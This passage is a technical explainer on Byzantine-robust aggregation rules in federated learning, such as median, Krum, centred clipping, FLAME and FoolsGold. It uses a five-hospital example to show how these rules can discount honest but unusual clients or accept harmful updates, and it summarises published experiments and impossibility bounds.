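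The server sets only the smoothing constant and the number of steps, and doesn't have to guess f. An update's weight falls gradually as its distance from the centre grows, so there is no sharp cutoff between normal and anomalous updates.

### Limiting how far an update can pull

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits its influence. The server chooses a reference point v, often the previous round's combined update, and a radius τ. If an update is further than τ from v, the server moves it towards v until it is exactly τ away. It then averages the results:

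new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (Δᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

The server can repeat the calculation from the new v. In a single calculation, no client can move the result by more than τ/n, however extreme its update.

Suppose v = 0. With τ = 0.05, E's push shrinks from +0.30 to +0.05, and the average of the five is 0. With τ = 0.10, E's push shrinks to +0.10 and the average is +0.01. With τ = 0.30, the server clips nothing and returns the correct +0.05, but an attacker could then shift the average six times as far as with τ = 0.05.

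τ therefore sets what counts as too far, and the right value depends on the scale of the updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), which introduced the method for i.i.d. data, reported that accuracy was very stable with values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000. Malkani had to choose τ more carefully for medical data, using 0.03 for the heart disease and breast cancer datasets but 1 for skin lesions. Malkani started from the median distance between honest updates and the previous combined update, then checked each choice against validation data. The operator of a real federation's server doesn't know which updates are honest, so they would have to estimate that distance from all of them.

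### Where the model ends up

In this example, later rounds don't correct the wrong step. When the model predicts q, each hospital's push is its prevalence minus q, so the middle push always comes from C and is 0.10 − q. Repeated median steps therefore settle at a prediction of 0.10, while averaging settles at the correct 0.15. Even if the model started at 0.15, the median push would be −0.05, and the server would move the model away from the correct prediction.

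The table shows the same calculation for the other rules. Centred clipping starts each round from v = 0.

| Rule | First result | Prediction after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.05 | 15% |
| Median | 0 | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Multi-Krum, f = 1, m = 4 | −0.0125 | 8.75% |
| Geometric median | 0 | 10% |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.05 | 0 | 10% |
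| Centred clipping, τ = 0.10 | +0.01 | 11.25% |

A prediction of 10 per cent accounts for only two thirds of the cases that the five hospitals have. The result is much worse for a disease that only one hospital sees. If A to D had no cases and E's rate stayed at 40 per cent, 8 per cent of all the patients would have the disease. But A to D would each push by −q, so the median would also be −q. Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median would give the same answer, and the prediction would sink towards zero.

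These errors can occur even when no hospital is unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes clients that alternate between −1 and +1. If three of five hospitals send +1 and two send −1, the average is +0.2, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1. No hospital's update is close to the average, so any rule based on finding a typical hospital must give the wrong answer. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that Krum has to pick the different honest clients about equally often, in addition to picking an honest client each time. In the five-hospital example, it picks hospital C in every round.

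### What an unusual hospital loses

The rules limit E's influence by different amounts. One way to measure that influence is to compare the result with E included to the result from A to D alone.

| Rule | Without E | With E | Change due to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.0125 | +0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 0.10 | −0.0125 | +0.01 | 0.0225 |
| Median | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | 0 |

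Multi-Krum excludes E's update completely. The distances between the updates never change, so this happens in every round, and the data from E's patients never affects the shared model.

The median still counts E as one hospital above the middle but ignores how far above it is, so a push of +0.03 would have the same effect as one of +300. The geometric median works in the same way with one parameter. With many parameters, each update pulls the result towards itself with equal strength, however far away it is. This in effect down-weights distant updates, because they have to move a long way to change the result.

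Clipping preserves the direction of E's difference from the reference point and some of its size. This partial influence adds up over many rounds, which is why centred clipping with τ = 0.10 settles at 11.25 per cent rather than 10. Clipping also gives a malicious hospital the same partial influence in every round. It harms an honest hospital less than exclusion would, but the protection against a malicious one is weaker by the same amount.

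### Comparing directions

Some defences look mainly at the direction of an update, because an attacker can easily change its length. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed a defence of this kind against backdoors, attacks that make a model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients' contributions.
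2. It groups the contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters. The smallest cluster it allows contains just over half the clients, and it drops every client outside the cluster.
3. It measures the length of every update, including the dropped ones, and shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length.
4. It averages what is left and adds random noise, which is meant to blur any backdoor that got through.

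The server assumes that malicious clients are a minority, but it doesn't need an estimate of how many there are. It has to choose how much noise to add. The server treats as anomalous any update that points away from the majority's direction, so a hospital with an unusual mix of diseases risks having its update dropped even if the update has a normal length. With six hospitals, the cluster of updates that the server keeps must have at least four members, so the server can drop up to two.

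The clipping in step 3 affects ordinary hospitals too. The median length of the five pushes is 0.02, so the server would shorten A's push as well as E's. If it had kept all five hospitals in step 2, their average after clipping would be 0. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median because it must lie within the range of honest lengths when most clients are honest. But roughly half the updates are always longer than the median, so the server shortens them even when there is no attack.

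FoolsGold is based on the opposite suspicion. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, developed it to stop one attacker from joining a federation under many names. The false participants, called sybils, all pursue the same goal, so their updates resemble one another. Fung and colleagues expected honest clients' updates to be more varied because their data differ. FoolsGold therefore penalises clients for being too similar:

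1. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. It can restrict the comparison to the parameters that matter most to the predictions.
2. For each client, it finds the highest similarity to any other client.
3. If client i has a lower maximum than client j, the server reduces i's similarity to j in proportion. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It protects an honest client that happens to look a little like a group of sybils.
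4. It recomputes each client's highest similarity, subtracts it from 1, and divides the results by the largest of them, so that at least one client scores 1.
5. It converts each score s into a weight, ln(s / (1 − s)) + 0.5, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

The last step makes the penalty severe. A client scoring below about 0.38 gets no weight, and one scoring above about 0.62 gets full weight.

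Suppose hospitals A and B belong to the same group, use the same scanners and treat similar patients, so their totals have a cosine similarity of 0.9. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. In step 4, A and B get 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and C, D and E get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After the division, the scores are 0.11 and 1. A and B lose all their weight, and the other three keep theirs. If A, B, C and D resembled one another this closely and only E was different, the server would train the model on E alone. With the same updates, Krum would instead choose one of the four and ignore E.

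Similarity does no harm when all the hospitals are equally alike, because the division in step 4 raises every score to 1. Fung and colleagues also found that FoolsGold stopped sybils even when honest clients had the same mix of data, and attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Random variation in training kept the honest clients' updates different from one another, while the sybils' poisoned data still made their updates differ from the honest ones. But in a test with one attacker on network-traffic data, the server penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

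FoolsGold was least effective against a single attacker, because there were no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum. This weakness makes FoolsGold a poor fit for most hospital federations, where members know one another and a false participant would have trouble joining even once.

### How many hospitals each rule needs

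No rule can offer a guarantee when half or more of the clients are Byzantine, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3, which is equivalent to requiring each update to have more than f neighbours, so that at least one is honest. With four hospitals and f = 1, each update would have only one neighbour. A malicious hospital could place its update very close to an honest one, and both would score close to zero.

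Bulyan needs at least seven hospitals to tolerate one bad client and eleven to tolerate two (n ≥ 4f + 3). None of the federations in FLamby is large enough to use it. The table, following Malkani, shows which rules are valid for four and six hospitals.

| Rule | 4 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
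| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Yes | Same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | No | Yes | No |
| Bulyan | No | No | No |

In two cases, trimming leaves only two values, so the trimmed mean is their average, which is also the median. With four hospitals and f = 2, half of the hospitals may be bad, so no rule is valid.

These limits count each hospital once. Nguyen and colleagues also weight clients equally, because a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. If a server weights the median by records instead, a hospital with more than half the records determines the result. In the skin lesion data, the weighted median would always equal the largest client's update. If that client were malicious, the weighted median would offer no protection, although six hospitals are enough for the unweighted median to protect against one malicious client.

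### Guessing the number of bad hospitals

The server has to set f before training, usually without evidence. If it guesses too low, the protection can fail completely. Suppose it uses the trimmed mean with f = 1, but D and E are both malicious and send 100. The server drops one of the 100s and A's −0.05, then averages −0.02, 0 and 100, which gives about 33. Chen and colleagues proved that training can diverge in such cases, meaning that the model gets worse without limit.

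The number of bad clients can also exceed f by chance if the server uses only some of the hospitals in each round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024). In the extreme case, the server picks one hospital at random each round. If one of five is malicious, the chance of avoiding it for ten rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A hospital federation can avoid this risk by using every hospital in every round.

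Setting f, the assumed number of bad hospitals, too high can distort the model even when every hospital is honest. Suppose A to D all have a prevalence of exactly 10 per cent, E has 40 per cent, and the server sets f = 1. A useful guarantee has to hold whichever hospital is bad. If E is bad, the other four agree perfectly, which leaves no room for error, so the rule must return exactly their update. But the server receives the same five numbers when E is honest, so it must return the same answer. The model then settles at 10 per cent when it should settle at 16.

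Chen and colleagues turned this argument into a general bound. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number for which

(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest updates from their average)

holds for every possible set of updates. If the server allows for f bad clients and there are actually a of them, with a no greater than f, then

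κ ≥ f / (n − a − f)

For six honest hospitals, the lower bound is 0.2 when f = 1 and 0.5 when f = 2. The right-hand side of the definition also includes the disagreement between honest hospitals, so setting f too high out of caution does more harm when their data differ more.

Actual rules may do worse than this bound. With six hospitals, one of them bad, and f = 1, the bound is 0.25. Bareilles and colleagues' formulas give κ values between 0.67 and 7.3 for Krum and between 1 and 3.7 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f. Multi-Krum has the better upper limit, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule is safer for six hospitals.

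Chen and colleagues tested how accuracy changes when the server wrongly guesses f, the number of malicious clients. They used the trimmed mean with 16 simulated clients and a collection of everyday photographs in ten classes. When all the clients were honest and their labels were very uneven (α = 0.1), accuracy was 65.6 per cent with f = 0, 48.5 per cent with f = 4 and 43.4 per cent with f = 7. When their labels were nearly even (α = 10), it fell only from 80.2 per cent with f = 0 to 77.9 per cent with f = 7. When four clients sent random noise and labels were uneven, accuracy was 11.5 per cent with f = 3, close to chance, and 54.6 per cent with f = 4. Real hospitals usually have less uneven labels than at α = 0.1, so they may lose less accuracy when the guess is too high.

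The median and the geometric median don't require the server to guess f, but they don't avoid the errors that a wrong guess causes. With an odd number of hospitals, the median is the same as a trimmed mean with the largest possible f, so using it means always preparing for the worst case. A small federation has few values of f to choose from. With five hospitals, f can only be 0, 1 or 2. In the example with pushes from −0.05 to +0.30, the trimmed mean returns the correct +0.05 when f = 0, but returns 0 when f is 1 or 2.

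## Two errors: honest hospitals discounted, harmful updates accepted

A server that compares updates can make two kinds of error. In a false rejection, it excludes or down-weights an honest hospital's update. In a false acceptance, it lets a harmful update influence the model as if it were honest. Either error can be partial, because rules such as centred clipping keep part of an update and remove the rest.

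The server's operator can usually make one error rarer by changing a setting, such as the clipping radius or f. When honest updates are widely spread, this makes the other error more common.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the server finds the median push, discards every push further than t from it, and averages the rest. The five hospitals have the same disease rates as before (5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 per cent), but a software fault at hospital D now records every patient as healthy. When the model predicts 10 per cent, D pushes by −0.10 instead of +0.02.

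The median push is now −0.02, which is B's. D's faulty push is 0.08 away from it and E's honest push is 0.32 away, so no value of t can keep E and reject D. The table shows where the model's prediction settles after many rounds.

| Threshold t | All honest: rejected | Prediction | D faulty: rejected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | E | 8.75% | D and E | 7.7% |
| 0.20 | E | 8.75% | E | 5.75% |
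| 0.35 | None | 15% | None | 12.6% |
| Correct answer | | 15% | | 15.75% |

The strictest threshold rejects D's faulty update, but it also rejects E's honest one, and would do so even if nothing were wrong at D. The middle threshold makes both errors, accepting D's update and rejecting E's, and gives the worst prediction. The loosest threshold gives the best prediction here, but only because D's fault is mild. It would also accept a faulty update more than four times as far from the median as D's.

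E's distance from the other hospitals causes the problem. Without E, a threshold of 0.06 would reject D when it was faulty and keep all four remaining hospitals when they were honest.

The correct answer rises to 15.75 per cent when D is faulty because D's real records no longer contribute. The defence doesn't cause that loss. Malkani uses a leave-out control, a training run without the hospital concerned, to separate the loss from the damage done by an attack.

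The assumed number of malicious clients, f, is a similar threshold. Chen and colleagues, whose test showed the danger of setting f too low, also measured how much accuracy falls when f is set too high during an attack. With four of 16 clients malicious and labels spread very unevenly across clients, accuracy fell from 54.6 per cent with f = 4 to 43.7 per cent with f = 7. When the labels were spread nearly evenly, it fell only from 75.8 to 74.0 per cent.

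### False rejection without an attacker

The clearest evidence of false rejection comes from tests in which every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They kept about half as many images of each successive digit, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. They sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among 20 clients (an appendix gives the number as 24). As a result, about half the clients had only the most common digit, and one client had all the images of the rarest digits.

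| Rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. data | Accuracy, non-i.i.d. data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

The losses are worse than they look because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. A model that recognised only the three most common digits could score about 87.5 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. A medical model could fail in the same way on rare diseases and still have a respectable overall accuracy.

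Centred clipping did not reduce performance, probably because its radius was wide enough to leave most honest updates almost unchanged. This makes it nearly the same as averaging when there is no attacker.

Larger training batches don't solve the problem. An honest update differs from the average for two reasons: the client used a random batch of its records, and its records differ from other clients' records. For a batch of b records,

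typical squared distance from the average ≈ (variance between records) / b + (the client's own difference)²

Only the first term shrinks as b grows. The disease rate in hospital E's batch typically differs from the hospital's true rate of 40 per cent by about 9 percentage points with batches of 32 patients, and by about 0.9 points with batches of 3,200. But E's true push is still 0.25 from the average of the five, so larger batches only make E stand out more consistently. With i.i.d. data, the second term is zero, so larger batches do bring honest updates closer together.

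Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, found even larger losses on a harder task. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, among 20 clients with very uneven labels (α = 0.1). When each client sent one gradient per round and nobody attacked, averaging reached 81 per cent accuracy. The geometric median reached 17 per cent, and Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

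When each client took 50 local training steps per round, averaging fell to 63 per cent, but the median rose to 58 and Krum to 27. The size of the loss therefore depends on the training method as well as the data and the rule.

The trimmed mean seems to do well in this study, with 81 per cent in the one-gradient test, but the server probably trimmed nothing when there were no attackers. Its results match the plain average to two decimal places in all four attack-free tests on handwritten digits. The server could have skipped trimming only because the experimenters knew there were no attackers. In the test by Chen and colleagues, where the server did trim honest clients, accuracy fell sharply.

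### Whom the server rejects

Accuracy doesn't show which clients a defence has excluded. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, counted the rejections directly. They studied a form of federated learning in which each client multiplies its update by its own loss before sending it. This gives more influence to clients whose data the shared model handles badly, so that the model improves fastest on their data.

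This multiplication deliberately makes unusual clients look more unusual. In the five-hospital example, when the model predicts 10 per cent, E's loss is about 0.98 and D's is about 0.37 if its records are correct. E's push is 15 times as large as D's before the multiplication and 40 times as large after it.

In each attacked round, the server received ten honest updates and four malicious ones, and it could reject up to four. Sun and colleagues used four public datasets, two of handwritten characters, one of photographs and one of news articles, and seven attacks. They compared three ways to screen the updates:

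- H-nobs rejects updates that are too long.
- BOBA checks whether an update could come from a mixture of the known classes.
- FUSE, their own method, checks both the size of an update and its fit to such a mixture. It needs 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class on the server.

The table gives the range across the four datasets, with the attacks and the first 300 rounds pooled. The first column of figures covers only the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

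| Screen | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 22.2–35.7% | 61.1–68.6% |
| BOBA | 0–5.6% | 14.3–36.8% |
| FUSE | 0–9.7% | 85.7–99.8% |

If H-nobs used all four rejections in every round, it must have rejected about 13 to 16 per cent of honest updates overall, so it rejected the high-loss clients about twice as often as honest clients in general. BOBA accepted the high-loss clients' updates but also accepted most of the malicious ones.

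The results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On every dataset, H-nobs rejected none of the malicious updates in at least one attack. In its worst case for fairness, it rejected 91.7 per cent of the high-loss honest updates.

FUSE failed in a similar way on the news articles. It caught every malicious update in six of the attacks and none in the seventh, where it rejected 68 per cent of the high-loss honest updates instead. When a server must reject a fixed number of updates, each malicious one it misses can lead it to reject an honest client's update.

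A defence can also discount honest clients when there are fewer attackers than it is set to reject. In one run on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept the number of rejections at four while reducing the number of malicious updates from four to zero. The share of honest clients' loss-weighted influence that remained after screening fell from 84 to 61 per cent in the worst case, but accuracy stayed stable, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop.

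These clients were artificial, and ordinary federated learning doesn't multiply updates by loss, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often a real federation would reject an unusual hospital. They do show that an update's length is a poor sign of malice when honest clients have good reasons to send long updates.

### Harmful updates inside the honest spread

If honest updates vary widely, a harmful one can fall within their range and still move the model a little in the wrong direction in every round.

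The more the hospitals' updates vary, the further a harmful update can be from the average without standing out. In the five-hospital example with correct records, the standard deviation of the pushes is about 0.127 with E and 0.026 without it. A harmful push one standard deviation from the average is therefore about five times as far from it when E is present.

The server could set the threshold from the spread itself, for instance by rejecting any push more than two standard deviations from the average. With five hospitals, this rule would never reject anything, not even a push of a million, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their average, which is 2 when n = 5. If the server instead compares each hospital with the average and standard deviation of the other four, E is 12 standard deviations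 away, so the server would reject it even though it is honest.

A harmful update can also appear normal on every measure the server uses. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model treat groups of people unequally while its overall accuracy stays close to normal. The malicious update is also normal in size. A rule based on distance can't detect the unfairness because it doesn't measure how the model treats each group.

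Karimireddy and colleagues tested an extreme case they called the mimic attack, in which the malicious clients all copy one honest client's update. Every update the server receives is then an honest one, and the harm comes only from counting one client several times. Five of the 25 clients were malicious. This time each digit was equally common overall, but each honest client still had data for only one or two digits.

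| Rule | Accuracy, i.i.d. data | Accuracy, non-i.i.d. data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Copying an honest client's update did little harm with i.i.d. data, because any such update roughly represented the others. With non-i.i.d. data, copying gave one client's digits too much influence. Averaging limited the damage because the other clients kept most of the weight. Krum and the medians, which are meant to protect the model, did worse than averaging.

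Some of Krum's fall to 37.33 per cent may not be due to the attack. Krum uses only one client's update in each round, which is a handicap when each client has examples of only one or two digits. The comparison between i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data can't separate the two errors because it doesn't include a run on the same non-i.i.d. data without attackers.

FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, should detect the copies and prevent a false acceptance. But it would also falsely reject the honest client whose update was copied, giving it no weight because its update is identical to the copies.

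Harmful updates can even look more normal than honest ones. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, a few of the 20 clients trained on digits with reversed labels, and Krum chose one of their updates almost every time. Their updates were probably closer to the middle because these malicious clients had access to images of all ten digits, while each honest client had only a narrow selection.

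More recent defences haven't removed the problem. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of ten and strongly non-i.i.d. data. Against the attack that damaged each one most, existing defences often did no better than guessing. Two common techniques, averaging each client's gradients over time and taking several local training steps per round, didn't consistently make the defences more robust with non-i.i.d. data, although they had helped considerably with i.i.d. data when combined with a step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours.

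### When plain averaging is safer

Averaging has no protection against a client that can send any update at all, but training normally on wrong labels restricts the updates a client can send. In the model with only an intercept, a hospital's push is its recorded disease rate minus the model's prediction. Wrong labels can't move the recorded rate outside 0 to 100 per cent, so the damage is limited.

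Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, analysed this case. They compared two distances:

- A is the furthest that a poisoned client's gradient can lie from the average honest gradient.
- ξ is the furthest that an honest client's gradient can lie from that average.

If δ is the fraction of poisoned clients, the squared error that remains after long training is at most proportional to δ²A² with plain averaging, where A measures how far the poisoned clients' updates are from the honest average. With a robust rule, the error is at most proportional to ρ²ξ², where ξ measures how far honest clients' updates are from that average, and a smaller ρ means the rule follows the average more closely. No rule can have a ρ below the smaller of δ / (1 − 2δ) and 1.

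Peng and colleagues also proved that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times δ² × min(A², ξ²). When A is no larger than ξ, the guarantee for averaging is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible for such methods. A robust rule may still do better than averaging on a particular dataset.

The five-hospital example shows why the condition matters. If D is again faulty, the correct prediction is 15.75 per cent, and the most unusual honest hospital, E, gives ξ = 0.24.

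| Fault at D | D's recorded disease rate | A | Average settles at | Median settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everyone as healthy | 0% | 0.16 | 12.6% | 8% |
| Reverses every label | 88% | 0.72 | 30.2% | 10% |

In the first case, A is smaller than ξ and averaging is closer to the correct answer. In the second, A is three times as large as ξ and the median is closer, even though it still doesn't account for how high E's disease rate is.

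Peng and colleagues then trained small networks on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which had poisoned labels. They used Dirichlet splits to vary how unevenly the labels were spread across clients. They also added the defences FABA, which repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups the gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| α | Poisoned client's labels | Average | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
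|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 | All flipped | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | Correct | 94.1% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | All flipped | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | Correct | 94.6% | 91.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | All flipped | 85.1% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

Averaging performed best when the labels were extremely uneven (α = 0.01), both with and without poisoning. When all labels were correct, false rejection alone lowered the trimmed mean's score by more than 14 points. But at α = 0.1, with all the poisoned client's labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points. When the clients were similar (α = 5), the choice of rule hardly mattered.

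This is a narrower argument for averaging hospitals' updates than the paper's title suggests. The differences in disease rates in the five-hospital example correspond to an α of about 7, much closer to the mildest setting than to the one where averaging won. Real hospitals also differ in their equipment and labelling, which the experiment didn't vary.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on the kind of fault. A label-mapping error at one hospital fits its assumptions exactly, and so does an employee altering diagnoses before training. An intruder who controls the hospital's server does not, because they can replace the update with anything. The people running the coordinating server usually can't know in advance which of these will occur.

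### Who bears each error

False rejection mainly harms the patients of the hospital that the server discounts. In the original example, where all five hospitals are honest, excluding E lowers the prediction from 15 to 8.75 per cent. The new prediction is closer to the true disease rate at hospitals A, B and C, and slightly further from it at D. The average gap across these four hospitals falls from 6.25 to 2.25 percentage points, while the gap at E grows from 25 to 31.25 points.

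The four typical hospitals therefore have little reason to complain, and a test on their patients would show an improvement. But some of their own patients can still be worse off. If E specialises in a rare disease, a patient with that disease at hospital A will also depend on a model that has learned little from E's cases.

False acceptance can harm everyone, because every hospital receives the same model. When D reverses every label and the server averages its update with the rest, the prediction rises from 15 to 30.2 per cent. This is further from the true disease rate at every hospital except E, so D's own patients are affected too. But the kind of attack that *Fairis* describes can harm mainly one group of patients while barely changing the overall accuracy, so it may be as hard to see in the average results as the exclusion of E.

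## Whether a server can tell an unusual hospital from a malicious one

All the rules described so far sometimes mistake an unusual hospital for a malicious one, or the reverse. No rule can fix this in general if the updates are the server's only evidence. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a "weird" update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or may come from a client with rare and valuable data, in which case the server should use it. They and others have formalised this problem in theorems that apply to every possible rule.

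### The argument, premise by premise

The argument needs four premises:

1. The server's only evidence is the updates.
2. An honest hospital with unusual patients could send a certain series of updates.
3. A malicious hospital could send exactly the same series.
4. The right model is different in the two cases.

The server's rule calculates the model from the updates alone. If the updates are the same whether a hospital is unusual or malicious, the rule returns the same model in both cases, and that model must be wrong in at least one of them.

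In the five-hospital example, the disease rates are 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 per cent, the last at the referral centre, E. When the model predicts q, E pushes by 0.40 − q. A malicious hospital could do the same by inventing records in which 40 per cent of patients are sick and training on them normally. Its push would match an honest E's in every round, so observing more rounds would not help distinguish the two.

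If E is honest, the model should predict 15 per cent. If E is malicious, the model should serve only the patients of A to D and predict 8.75 per cent. The best compromise is the midpoint, 11.875 per cent, which is off by about 3.1 percentage points in both cases. Any other prediction is further off in one of them. Choosing a prediction at random doesn't help, because the two errors always add up to at least 6.25 points, so the average error in at least one case is still at least 3.1 points.

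The server can't be sure of the other four hospitals either. If A is the malicious one, the right prediction for the rest is 17.5 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points several answers are from the target in each case.

| Prediction | All honest (target 15%) | E malicious (target 8.75%) | A malicious (target 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75% (Multi-Krum) | 6.25 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 10% (median) | 5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
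| 11.875% | 3.125 | 3.125 | 5.625 |
| 13.125% | 1.875 | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| 15% (plain average) | 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The targets when B, C or D is malicious lie between the last two, so the answer with the smallest worst error is 13.125 per cent, which may still be wrong by almost 4.4 percentage points. The plain average has a smaller worst error here than the median, but only because the malicious hospital sends a believable update.

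For this simple model, with at most one malicious hospital among n, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is

(highest disease rate − lowest disease rate) / (2(n − 1))

This is 4.4 percentage points with five hospitals, but it would be less than 0.4 with 50 hospitals and the same extremes. The problem is therefore much harder for a small federation than for a large one with equally varied patients.

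Premise 2 limits the argument to believable updates. No disease rate can exceed 100 per cent, so no honest hospital could change this parameter by 100, and the server can safely reject such an update. The more varied honest hospitals are, the wider the range of believable updates a malicious one can send.

### The error that training can't remove

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their version, δ is the fraction of clients that are Byzantine, and ζ² is the fixed limit on gradient dissimilarity, written earlier as G². For any training method, there are clients for which the honest clients' average gradient at the final model has a squared length of at least cδζ², where c is a positive constant that is the same for every federation. At the best model for the honest clients, this gradient would be zero.

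Their proof compares two situations. In one, every client is honest, but a fraction δ have data that fit a different model from the other clients' data. In the other, the same fraction are malicious and imitate honest clients with such data.

The size of the error follows from how far apart the two groups can be. If a few clients account for all the disagreement, each of them can be about ζ/√δ from the others before the average squared distance exceeds ζ². Together they move the overall average by about

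δ × ζ/√δ = √δ × ζ

and squaring this gives δζ². In the five-hospital example, δ is 0.2 and the dissimilarity is 0.016, so δζ² is about 0.0032. The unavoidable error of 0.031 between the first two cases has a square of about 0.001, or 30 per cent of that.

The proof assumes that the training method has full access to every client's loss function, including the invented ones, so more rounds, bigger batches or more records can't remove the error. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that some methods achieve an error of this order, so the bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor.

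A server that allows for more malicious hospitals than there are can also end up with a worse model. Chen and colleagues proved that the earlier bound on a single aggregation step, which grows with f even when every hospital is honest, carries over to the trained model.

### The breakdown point

The bound above uses the fixed limit on disagreement. In their 2023 paper, Allouah and colleagues used the more general (G, B) assumption instead, where B sets how fast the disagreement can grow. They proved that no method can offer a guarantee unless

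f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. With B = 0 it is one half, the limit that researchers already knew, and it falls as B rises. Even below the breakdown point, the honest clients' loss can exceed its minimum by at least

(1/(8μ)) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

where μ measures how sharply their average loss curves.

A simplified version of the proof shows where B comes from. Suppose one weight in the model matters only for patients with a rare finding. Hospitals A, B and C have no such patients, so their updates don't change that weight. E's updates pull it towards 10, and D's pull it equally strongly towards 0. The right value is 10 if D is lying and 0 if E is lying, but the server can't tell which, because the other three hospitals' updates provide no evidence about this weight. The same would be true if E's value were 1,000, so there is no limit to how wrong the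 model might be.

If D is the liar, the four honest gradients are 0, 0, 0 and some number g. Their average is g/4. Their dissimilarity is 3g²/16, which is three times the square of the average, so B² = 3. The breakdown point is then 1/(2 + 3), or exactly one hospital in five.

Allouah and colleagues' full proof divides the clients into groups of f, n − 2f and f. The middle group pulls weakly towards 0 rather than not at all. When f/n is at or above the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues can weaken that pull and increase the disagreement at the same time without violating the (G, B) assumption, so the error grows without limit. Below the breakdown point, the assumption limits the error from this construction to the value given above.

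A federation is in danger when the honest hospitals with evidence about some part of the model do not outnumber the hospitals that may be malicious. Rearranging the condition gives B² < n/f − 2.

| Hospitals | Malicious | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 98 |

A second malicious hospital among six lowers the limit on B² from 4 to 1. Even when B is zero, it quadruples the factor f / (n − (2 + B²)f), from 0.25 to 1. With six hospitals and one of them malicious, the factor is 1/(4 − B²), which rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

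| B² | Factor multiplying G² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2 |
| 3.9 | 10 |

In the intercept-only model, B is 0 because the hospitals' updates differ by the same amount whatever the model predicts. That federation reaches its breakdown point only when half the hospitals are malicious, and its error comes entirely from G.

It is hard to say what B² is for a real federation. Even in experiments where they knew which clients were honest, Allouah and colleagues had to approximate it. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, they proved that the assumption holds with

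B² = 2L/μ − 1

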